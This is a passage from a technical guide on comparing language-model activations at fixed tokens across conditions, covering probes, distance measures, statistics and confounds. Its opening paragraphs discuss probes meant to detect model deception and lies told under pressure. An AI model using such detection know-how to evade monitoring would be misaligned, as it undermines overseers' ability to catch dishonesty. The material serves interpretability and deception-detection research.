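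The main weakness of this design is that the result depends entirely on the opening, the only part that differs between the texts. Any two openings differ in several ways at once, so a probe trained on "honest" and "deceptive" openings may respond to traces of those words or to the idea of playing a role. The probe trained on the original pair of instructions had an AUROC of only 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on another pair, written for dishonesty under pressure, reached 0.697, but the researchers chose that pair after seeing the results.

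Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices matter most. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the selection of tokens, such as the first five, the first ten or all but the last five:

| Choice | Share of the variation in performance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of the variation in performance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
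| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The small effect of token selection makes sense for this design, since no selection from identical replies can create a difference in vocabulary. This does not mean that the selection never matters.

In a 2026 experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, standardizing the test texts raised or lowered a probe's AUROC depending on which tokens the probe used. The training texts were honest and deceptive role-play responses that differed in wording. The test texts were answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately wrong. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens. Replacing each test response with a standard sentence that gave only the chosen answer raised the first probe's AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 but lowered the second's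 from 0.58 to 0.39. The replacement changed the wording, the length and the position of the answer all at once, so it isn't clear which of these was responsible.

A researcher could also combine the designs by learning a direction from identical passages, where the control is tightest, and then testing it at commas in natural conversations. If the direction separates friendly from hostile conversations there too, it is unlikely to be a product of the particular openings.

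### One content word in several subjects

Marques and colleagues also take natural text, but they compare a content word, such as "current", across subjects. For each subject, they choose a specific Wikipedia category, such as "Electricity", "Finance" or "Physical geography". A broad category like "Geography" would include both economic and physical geography, and so mix meanings they want to keep apart. They fix these choices before extracting any activations, so that nobody can pick the categories that give the clearest result.

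The toolkit then collects only the introductions of the articles in each category and its direct subcategories, so that long articles don't dominate. It searches each introduction for the word, uses the word's character position to find the matching token, and records the activation there in every layer. Finally, it measures how well the word's activations separate for each pair of subjects. The manual describes the procedure but reports no results.

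The search ignores capitalization, so it can mix "Current" with "current", and the subjects may then already differ at layer 0. The manual recommends checking for this, but searching for a single token ID would be simpler.

A content word is a better choice than a function word or punctuation mark when the question is about that word, such as whether a model distinguishes the meanings of "current". It may also be better when the property being studied belongs to a particular thing in the text. For example, to study how a model represents a false claim about Paris, one could compare the activations at "Paris" in true and false sentences, as long as the claim comes before the name. Some models also seem to store little information at punctuation marks, as Gemma did in the experiments with logic puzzles.

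Function words are usually more suitable than content words for studying a property of the whole text, such as hostility or honesty, because they are common and their meanings are more stable. The meaning of a content word such as "current" can change with the subject. Its activation in an article about electricity may differ from its activation in an article about finance because the model represents a different meaning, or only because words such as "voltage" came earlier. Comparing the activations of "the" in the same articles would help to separate these explanations, since it shows how much the subject alone changes an activation. If the activation of "current" differs much more than that of "the", the change in meaning is probably part of the reason.

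## Measuring the difference and testing it

Running the chosen texts through the model gives the researcher one activation for every fixed token in every layer. No standard procedure exists for turning them into a result, but these steps avoid the main problems of pooled averages:

1. In each document, average the activations at each fixed token, separately for every layer.
2. For each token, average these document averages within each condition, then subtract one condition from the other.
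3. To get a single figure, combine the tokens' differences with weights chosen in advance.
4. Report the result for every token and layer, including those where the conditions do not differ.

If $\bar h_j(v)$ is the average activation at token $v$ in document $j$, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of documents that contain the token, steps 2 and 3 are

$$d(v)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{j\in A}\bar h_j(v)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j\in B}\bar h_j(v),\qquad D=\sum_v w_v\,d(v)$$

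where the weights $w_v$ add up to one.

Averaging within each document first keeps long documents from dominating the result. If one hostile conversation has 90 commas and nine others have 10 each, a simple average over all 180 commas gives the long one half the weight. With document averages, each conversation gets a tenth. A document without "of" can't be included in the comparison at "of", so comparisons at different tokens may use different sets of documents, and the researcher should report how many documents each comparison uses.

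The weights must be the same in both conditions. Averaging all the fixed tokens in each condition and then subtracting gives commas more weight in the condition that has more of them, which brings back a smaller composition effect. Equal weights are the simplest choice. Weights based on frequency are closer to ordinary text, but the comma and "the" then largely determine the result. Either way, a combined figure can hide differences between tokens. With equal weights, a shift of +0.4 at the comma and one of −0.4 at "the" cancel out.

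### Measures and their weaknesses

The length of $d(v)$ is the simplest measure of how far apart the conditions are, but chance alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, each varying independently between documents with a standard deviation of 1, and each condition has 100 documents. Even if the conditions don't differ, the expected squared length is 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 82, a length of about 9.1. A real difference with a length of 3 would raise this only to about 9.5. Researchers can correct for this by splitting the documents into two halves, calculating $d(v)$ in each, and taking the dot product of the two vectors. The chance parts are independent, so they average out, and the expected result is the squared length of the real difference. Lengths in different layers are also hard to compare, because activations tend to grow with depth. Dividing each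 length by the typical spread in its layer helps.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it avoids the growth problem. The researcher can use it to check whether commas from the same condition are more alike than commas from different conditions. But activations in many models share a common direction, which raises the similarity between all of them. Ethayarajh found that the average similarity between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A similarity of 0.95 between two commas would therefore be high in those middle layers but low in the last.

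Subtracting the average for random words doesn't fully solve this, because a few of the numbers in an activation can determine the whole result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of the individual coordinates:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They applied this to 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates each. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the average similarity. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain. In the last layer, the results were:

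| Model | One coordinate removed | Three coordinates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| BERT | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| XLNet | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions" and reached similar conclusions for ordinary distance. Like massive activations, these dimensions respond especially strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. An uncorrected comparison at full stops may therefore measure little besides the rogue dimensions. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so they can dominate the measure even when they have little effect on a model's predictions.

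The most successful correction was to standardize each coordinate, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between words then matched human ratings better in nearly every layer. Subtracting the average alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot. For a comparison at commas, it makes sense to calculate the average and standard deviation from commas, with both conditions weighted equally. The subtracted average cancels in a difference between the conditions' means, so only the division affects the result. Standardizing also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

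The silhouette score measures whether the two conditions form separate clusters. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own condition and $b$ its average distance to those in the other condition. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the researcher averages it over all activations. A value near 1 means two tight, separate clusters, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. Marques and colleagues recommend calculating it for two conditions at a time. With three or more, $b$ is the distance to the nearest other group only, so two similar conditions lower each other's scores while the third looks unusually distinct.

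The silhouette score can miss a real difference because it counts variation in every direction. If the conditions in the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates lie 10 standard deviations apart along one direction, that direction is enough to separate them almost perfectly. But two activations from the same condition are typically about 90.5 apart, and two from different conditions about 91.1, so the score is only about 0.006. The problem is less extreme in real activations, which vary in fewer independent ways, but a low score still doesn't mean that the conditions are the same.

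A linear probe can find such a direction, but it can also appear to find one when none exists. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 200 documents, it can usually separate the training documents perfectly whatever their labels, so only its performance on unseen documents is evidence of a real difference. The difference of means can also serve as a probe, but it ignores how much the activations vary along that direction for unrelated reasons. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this variation, but it has to estimate how every coordinate varies with every other.

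Linear discriminant analysis can need a lot of data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. In Llama 3.2 3B, increasing the training set for linear discriminant analysis from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million raised the AUROC on new questions from 0.56 to 0.61. With a few hundred documents, the difference of means or a strongly regularized linear probe is the safer choice.

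The researcher can count how often each SAE feature is active at the fixed token. A feature might be active at 12% of commas in hostile conversations and 3% in friendly ones. A few extreme values can't distort this rate, but it doesn't measure how strongly the feature is active. A feature that is active at every comma, but twice as strongly in hostile conversations, has a rate of 100% in both, so it is worth reporting the average activation too.

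The best measure depends on the purpose. Standardized distance works well for comparing layers, the silhouette score shows whether the difference is large relative to everything else that varies, and a probe shows whether the difference is detectable at all. Of the three, only a probe can test whether a difference learned at one token is useful at another.

### Training at "the" and testing at commas

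A probe that separates friendly from hostile conversations at commas may rely on something specific to commas. Houghton and colleagues isolated the part of the noun–verb difference that was specific to each word, and could still use it to predict whether the word was a noun or a verb, with a score of up to 0.94. Good performance at one token is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a direction shared by other tokens.

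A stricter test is to train the probe at "the" in some documents and test it at commas in the rest. The documents should be separate because "the" and a comma in the same document share much of their context. The researcher should also test the probe at "the" in the unseen documents. She should then train and test another probe at commas, using the same split. Otherwise she can't tell whether a poor result comes from the change of token, the new documents, or a lack of information at commas.

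Neuroscientists have used this design for years. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish apples from bananas using brain activity recorded while people look at them, and is then tested on activity recorded while people touch them. If the classifier succeeds, some of the brain's response to the objects is common to sight and touch. In the language-model test, "the" and the comma take the place of sight and touch.

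Success has a narrower meaning than it may seem to. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, point out that it rules out only the extreme case in which the two representations have nothing in common. They recommend also testing whether performance drops between the two settings. Applied to tokens, their scheme looks like this:

| | At commas, no better than chance | At commas, better than chance |
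|---|---|---|
| No significant drop from "the" to commas | Inconclusive | Direction probably shared, at least largely |
| Significant drop from "the" to commas | Direction probably specific to "the", at least largely | Inconclusive |

The bottom right cell is probably the most common outcome. Soto and Narasiwodeyar are cautious about this outcome because brain scans measure neurons indirectly and can make different patterns look alike. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, so the size of the drop should be more informative. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, most of what the probe learned at "the" works at commas, while a fall to 0.55 means very little does. Even perfect transfer doesn't show that the shared direction represents hostility, because a difference in topic could shift both tokens in the same way.

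The researcher can also compare the two differences directly. *How are linear representations learned?* defines an "abstraction score", the cosine similarity between the difference vectors for one property in two contexts, and shows that it predicts how well a linear probe transfers between them. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses shapes in two colors, but the same calculation works for tokens:

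$$\alpha=\cos\big(d(\text{the}),\,d(\text{comma})\big)$$

Noise lowers this similarity score when the two vectors come from different documents, and can raise it when they come from the same documents, because an unusual document shifts both vectors. Splitting the documents in half corrects for both effects. Suppose the vector for "the" in one half has a similarity of 0.6 with the vector for "the" in the other half, and 0.5 with the vector for the comma in that other half. If the comma's two vectors also have a similarity of 0.6, the estimated similarity between the two directions without noise is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

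When a probe trained at one token fails at another, the result is harder to interpret than a success, and the cause is sometimes trivial. If friendly and hostile conversations typically score 1 and 3 at "the", a probe trained there will have its threshold at 2. At commas, the scores might be 5 and 7 because the comma itself adds 4 to every score. The probe would then classify every conversation as hostile and be right half the time, although the gap between friendly and hostile scores is unchanged. AUROC avoids this problem for a linear probe because it depends only on the order of the scores.

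Other failures are real but still don't show that the information is missing. Bhandari and colleagues put "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes at that word to classify whether the word was correct. They then tested these probes at the last token of the answer, without the added word. A small neural network transferred well in Gemma 2 2B, with an AUROC of 0.70. In Llama 3.2 3B, only two of the four kinds of probe beat chance, at about 0.56, and none did in Qwen2.5 3B. Yet probes trained at the last token, in earlier layers, reached 0.75 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, so the information was present there. The change of token may not be the only reason the transfer failed, because the task changed too. In training, a wrong answer followed by "False" counted as a positive example.

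Formatting can have a similar effect. In a test in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), linear probes in random networks were right 20.6% to 28.9% of the time on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11.1% to 12.2% after the researchers removed the numbers. Removing them also shifted every later token to an earlier position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) got worse performance when it applied a direction learned at the last token of each text to every token and took the highest score. The paper notes that a direction learned from all the tokens might have done better.

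Probe accuracy can fall far below chance. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to recognize people's roles from pairs such as doctor and nurse, then tested them on a new pair, driver and passenger. At the end of the sentence, the probes were right only 28% of the time, so reversing every answer would have made them right 72% of the time. The paper attributes this to the probing setup. At the word for the person, the same kind of probe was right 59% to 64% of the time. A researcher who gets a result well below 50% should look for a reversed pattern in the test's design rather than conclude that the model lacks the information.

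Transfer can also work in only one direction. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study in which a classifier trained on imagined actions recognized performed ones, but not the other way round. It is therefore best to test transfer both from "the" to commas and from commas to "the". They also describe an early failure to find transfer between performing and watching an action in one brain region. Later researchers found it there after choosing their measurement points differently, so a single failed transfer between tokens should also be interpreted with caution.

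### Counting documents instead of tokens

Whichever measure the researcher chooses, she needs to know how large a result chance could produce. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but the commas in one conversation aren't independent. Treating them as independent is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates pseudoreplication with ten measurements on each of two rats. The rats come from a population with an average of 50, and the test is whether the data are consistent with that average. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which seems to rule out 50. Using one average per rat gives 0.29, which is compatible with 50. More measurements would describe these two rats better but reveal little about other rats.

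How serious the problem is depends on how similar the observations within one document are. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between documents:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect, for groups of $m$ observations:

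$$\text{DE}=1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

Suppose a condition has 100 documents with 50 commas each, and the correlation within documents is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 49 = 10.8, so the 5,000 commas give about as much information as 463 independent ones (5,000/10.8). A standard error calculated as if all the commas were independent is too small by a factor of √10.8, or about 3.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar increase in language-model data, where grouping questions by the passage they referred to tripled the standard error on one reading test.

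More commas per document would hardly help:

| Documents | Commas per document | Total commas | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 463 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |

With 100 documents and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number can't exceed 100/0.2 = 500, however many commas each document contains. If all the commas in a document had the same activation, it would be 100, the number of documents. When documents differ in length, as they usually do, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests setting $m$ to the average number of commas per document if the numbers are similar, or to the largest number to be cautious. The correlation also differs between directions, so a single value can't describe a whole activation.

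Averaging within documents, the first step of the procedure, already accounts for this. The analysis then has 100 values per condition, each more precise than a value from a single comma, and their average is exactly as precise as an average over 463 independent commas.

Sometimes even the document is too small a unit. If a researcher generates 50 conversations from each of five friendly and five hostile system prompts, she has 500 conversations but only ten independent prompts. Conversations from the same prompt may share wording and tone that have nothing to do with hostility. Standard formulas for grouped data are unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a recommended minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests meant to give 5% false positives can give 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals for grouped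 data can fail in small samples.

Shuffling the labels avoids these formulas. The researcher randomly reassigns "friendly" and "hostile" to whole documents, keeping all the tokens of a document together, and repeats the analysis. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one}}{N+1}$$

In a permutation test, shuffling the labels of individual commas would break up the similarity within documents and make the real result look more significant than it is. If ten prompts generated all the conversations, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of the prompts instead. There are only 252 ways to divide ten prompts into two groups of five, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.004 however many conversations there are.

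When the same passage follows both a friendly and a hostile opening, a researcher can subtract one activation from the other for each passage, which removes what the two versions have in common, and test the difference by randomly swapping the labels within pairs. If the values in the two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated passages. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

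Testing many tokens and layers makes false positives more likely. Five tokens in a model with 32 layers and an embedding layer give 165 comparisons, and about eight of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if nothing differed. Testing a million SAE features would give about 50,000 such false positives. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons made, not just those the user wants to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, would require the smallest of the 165 p-values to be at most 0.05/165, or about 0.0003. The common choice of 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.001, so the researcher would need at least 3,299 shuffles.

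An alternative is to record the largest result across all tokens and layers in each shuffle, and compare the largest real result with these shuffled maxima. The measures must be on a comparable scale, or the largest result will come from the layer with the longest activation vectors.

Running the whole analysis on two random halves of the friendly conversations is also a useful check, because the halves have no systematic difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test that compares two samples from the same model. If the friendly halves often show a statistically significant difference, the error estimates are too small or the code has a bug.

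### Choosing a layer

The first check is at the embedding layer, where the result is known in advance. If the model adds no position vectors at the start, all commas have the same activation at layer 0, so the distance between conditions must be zero and the AUROC of any probe must be exactly 0.5. The silhouette score is less useful here because $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors, a probe at layer 0 can use only position. If its AUROC reaches 0.65 at commas, the commas in the two conditions tend to occur at different positions, and the researcher should match those positions before interpreting any later layer.

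At the other end of the model, the last layer seems a natural choice because the text has been through all the processing. But a small difference there doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinction. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared activations at words with two meanings, such as "bank", in different sentences. The cosine distances for words with unrelated meanings were largest in the middle layers:

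| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Scott and colleagues also converted each layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. These predictions differed most in the late layers, where the activations had moved closer together again. When they swapped late-layer activations between two sentences, the predictions also swapped, with about 95% of the ten most likely tokens matching those of the other sentence. The late activations evidently still carried the distinction. The high match is not very surprising, though, because few layers remain after a late swap to change the prediction.

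However, the distances may have little to do with meaning. In several sentence pairs, the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word. "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam" both have only "The" before "crane", so a left-to-right model has the same activation at "crane" in both. In other pairs, the earlier words differ without revealing the meaning. A control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", gave smaller distances in Llama, but they followed the same pattern across layers, with 0.113 in the early layers, 0.223 in the middle and 0.190 in the late ones. The late decline may therefore be a general property of the model's activations, in which case the warning could also apply to fixed tokens such as "the" and the comma.

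The distance measure may also cause part of the decline. Scott and colleagues used cosine distance without correcting for a common direction or for dominant coordinates. They argue that the lack of correction can't explain their result, because another study found that activations in left-to-right models are most alike in the middle layers, which should make distances there smaller. But Ethayarajh found GPT-2's activations to be most alike in the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that late layers that had seemed to represent word meaning poorly did about as well as the middle layers, or better, once the activations were standardized. Scott and colleagues did not test whether a linear probe could separate the meanings in each layer, which would help settle the question.

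The opposite problem can also occur in late layers, where a large difference may mainly reflect which words the model is about to predict. Plotting the difference at every layer makes both problems easier to spot. A difference that appears in the middle layers and persists is more convincing than one that appears only at the end, and a decline in the last layers is no reason to dismiss the earlier difference.

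A researcher who needs a single layer, for example to train a final probe, should choose it using documents that are not in the final test. Bhandari and colleagues chose the layer with the best AUROC on a separate set of questions and kept it for every later test. The best layers for their neural-network probes were near the middle of all three models. On new questions from the same dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.76 in Gemma, from 0.76 to 0.69 in Llama and from 0.79 to 0.73 in Qwen. Some of that drop may come from differences in how they built the two sets, but a score used to select the layer and tune the probe will usually be too high.

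## Differences that remain when the token is the same

If the commas in friendly and hostile conversations still differ after all these tests, the difference is unlikely to come from chance or from the comma's own embedding. Hostility could explain it, but the two groups of commas may also follow different words, come from conversations on different subjects, or appear at different distances from the start of the conversation. Matching the token removes none of these confounds, so each needs its own test.

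### A grid made of preceding words

Attention can copy the word before a comma into the activation at the comma. A dispute about Llama 3.1 8B shows how easily a researcher can mistake this copied information for something more abstract.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. They moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour and gave the model only the resulting list, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". They then averaged each word's layer 26 activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. After 1,400 tokens, the plot resembled the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

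This is in effect a fixed-token comparison, with content words in place of commas.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model rearranges its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to predict valid next steps. They measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

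Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to the current word's neighbours. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, as one would expect if the model needed a map first.

They also considered whether the model copies neighbours from earlier in the text. If a word had to appear only once for the model to copy its neighbours correctly, the expected accuracy with $n$ words after $l$ tokens would be about $1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$. For a grid of 25 words, that is 98% after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, and a rule that required two appearances did not fit either. But this only rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances.

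*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. When "apple" reappears, induction heads attend to the word that followed it last time and raise that word's probability. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of "apple", so the model can make valid predictions without a map.

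The first kind of head could also produce the grid. If the activation at "apple" contains a copy of whichever word came before, the average over many occurrences contains a little of each neighbour. Arditi tested this idea on random vectors, adding to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of words next to word $i$. One such step was enough to make the grid appear. The arithmetic is easy to check. Random vectors with 4,096 numbers are almost at right angles, so "apple", in a corner, and "bird", beside it, start with a cosine similarity of about 0. After mixing, "apple" contains half of "bird" and "bird" contains a third of "apple", which raises their similarity to about 0.59. Two words with no neighbours in common, and not next to each other, stay at 0.

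Arditi then switched off attention heads in Llama, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The grid survived without the main induction heads, even though the model's predictions had become much worse. This is also evidence against the possibility that the grid reflects those predictions. The two are hard to separate because the walk can go back as easily as forward, so the words that come before "apple" are the same ones that can come after it.

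Individual activations also fit the copying account. Activations at the same word clustered by the preceding word. For example, when "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words.

Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so they don't fully explain why the grid appears late. Larger samples can't explain the delay either, because Park and colleagues averaged over 50 tokens however long the walk was. Arditi suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), which describes mixing that continues across layers and context, may offer a fuller account.

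### Does the model use the grid?

The grid could be a by-product of copying and still help the model. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that together contained most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions made no difference. Also switching off the two strongest copying heads reduced accuracy further, so the effects of the two interventions are at least partly separate. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how the copying heads help the model.

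Random directions are a weak control, however. The directions that show the grid are also among those that best distinguish the 16 words, so removing them makes the words harder for the model to distinguish, whether or not it has a map. A fairer control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect their places on the grid.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same geometry in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model. The models continued a walk correctly when it was in their own reply and the next word came immediately after it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the geometry was about equally clear. Lepori and colleagues therefore call these representations largely "inert". This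 doesn't contradict Ransome, because a representation could help with the next word and be useless a few tokens later.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) take the middle position that copying and inferred structure work side by side. They alternated between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words in both. Plots of each word's average activation showed both shapes, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. This evidence is mainly visual, and their numerical measure for the ring, a normalized Dirichlet energy, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text got longer, indicating a worse match.

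They also ran two interventions. In the first, they paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word and moved the final activation from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. In late layers, this made the model favour the word's neighbours on the grid, including some that had never been next to it in the ring prompt. But those neighbours could have followed the word many times in the grid prompt. By layer 30 of 32, the activation probably contains a nearly finished prediction, which the model could have produced by copying from those earlier occurrences.

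The second intervention is more convincing. They subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added the resulting vector to new ring prompts. At the strength they report, this moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated with shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single vector can't encode every word's neighbours, but if each word kept its place throughout, the vector could simply make the four words in the middle of the grid more likely. Those words come up about twice as often as the ones in the corners and have more neighbours. It was also much harder to promote words that had not been neighbours in the ring prompt.

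It is therefore still unclear whether Llama has anything like a map. The dispute does establish that copies of the preceding word leave a large trace at the current token, and that averaging turns these copies into a pattern that looks like knowledge of the whole text. This matters more for the fixed-token method than whether Llama has a map. Activations at commas in hostile conversations may differ from those in friendly ones merely because more of the commas follow words like "rude".

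To test this, a researcher can compare only commas that follow the same word in both conditions, such as "then" or "however". If the difference falls from 3 to 0.5, most of it probably came from the preceding word. She can also switch off the previous-token heads and measure the difference again. This second test needs a control in which she switches off the same number of other heads.

### Words a little further back

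If only the preceding word is matched, all the earlier words can still differ, but requiring five or ten matching words would leave hardly any commas to compare. Sorting the positions by which words occur nearby is more practical. Jo (2026) did this in *Committed Before Reasoning*, a study of whether a model's answer is fixed before the model writes it.

Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo took activations from 22 responses at five places before the answer and used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to predict whether Qwen3-8B would answer "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "drive" 83% of the time on unrelated texts, so "walk" was the more informative reply.

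The text before an answer is full of both words, so the oracle might only be picking up words near the chosen place. Jo therefore sorted the 110 cases in two ways, first by the words in the five-token span that supplied the activations, and then by the words within 25 tokens on either side:

| Where Jo looked | Words present | Oracle said "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| The span itself | "Walk" | 2 of 8 |
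| The span itself | No "walk" | 64 of 102 |
| The span itself | "Drive" but no "walk" | 5 of 8 |
| 25 tokens either side | Only "walk" | 12 of 13 |
| 25 tokens either side | Both | 52, against 20 for "drive" |

The words in the span can't explain the result. The wider surroundings matter more, since the oracle nearly always said "walk" when only that word was nearby. In most cases both words were nearby, and "walk" was still the more common answer. Counting each response once, "walk" had the majority in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts. It had the majority in all six responses that went on to recommend driving.

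Jo concludes that the oracle is not just recovering text. This conclusion holds for the five-token span, but less firmly for the wider context. Qwen3-8B processes tokens from left to right, so the 25 tokens after a span can't have affected its activations, and some cases may therefore be in the wrong group. "Both words nearby" also covers a passage with "walk" six times and "drive" once. The unrelated prompts differ from the car-wash responses in subject as well as in the model's likely answer.

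The researcher could adapt this procedure to commas by listing openly hostile words and recording how many tokens before each comma the last one occurred. If the difference between conditions is large within five tokens of such a word and gone after 25, the commas probably carry a short-lived trace of it. If the difference is just as large after 200 tokens, local copying is a poor explanation. The list will always be incomplete, though, and attention can reach back any distance within the context window.

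### The vocabulary of the whole text

A text's subject can affect a model's activations at every comma, even commas far from any word that reveals the subject. The subject changes which words are likely throughout the text, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of the subject. If most of the hostile conversations are about politics and most of the friendly ones are about cooking, activations at their commas could differ because of the subject rather than the hostility.

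Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, tested how much of this information older models keep. They used a statistical method that treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a list of word probabilities. A linear probe recovered information about a document's mixture from the activations of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. The researchers also trained small models on artificial documents in which word order meant nothing. In the hardest version, a probe on a small transformer identified the main topic correctly 70.5% of the time, while a much simpler model that only learned a vector for each word reached 79.4%.

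So a probe can identify the topic from the text's vocabulary alone. This matches the earlier finding that function words in medical abstracts reveal the specialty. Because topic depends so little on word order, shuffling the words before each comma is a useful test. If a difference remains after shuffling, the choice of words is enough to explain it. If the difference disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike most of the model's training data and may disturb the activations in other ways.

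It is better to keep topic from being confused with hostility in the first place, by writing both friendly and hostile conversations on each subject. The researcher can then find the difference between friendly and hostile activations using conversations about politics and cooking, and test whether it also distinguishes friendly from hostile conversations about football. If it does, topic is unlikely to explain the difference, though shared wording still might, since hostile people may use the same insults on all three subjects.

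### The word the model is about to predict

The activations at the commas may also differ because the model predicts different next words, such as "thanks" in a friendly conversation and an insult in a hostile one. The colon before an assistant's reply is the extreme case. Punctuation may be especially prone to such differences. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model used line breaks to plan the words that followed.

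The researcher can check whether the difference grows towards the last layers, and can also multiply the difference vector by the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores. If a few words, such as insults, score much higher than the rest, next-token prediction probably explains part of the difference.

Comparing only commas followed by the same word does not control for differences in the model's predictions. For example, "and" might follow two commas, but the model could have given it a probability of 60% in one case and 5% in the other. It is better to match commas by the model's predicted probabilities, or to include its next-token scores as another explanatory variable, as Yan and colleagues did with their artificial sequences.

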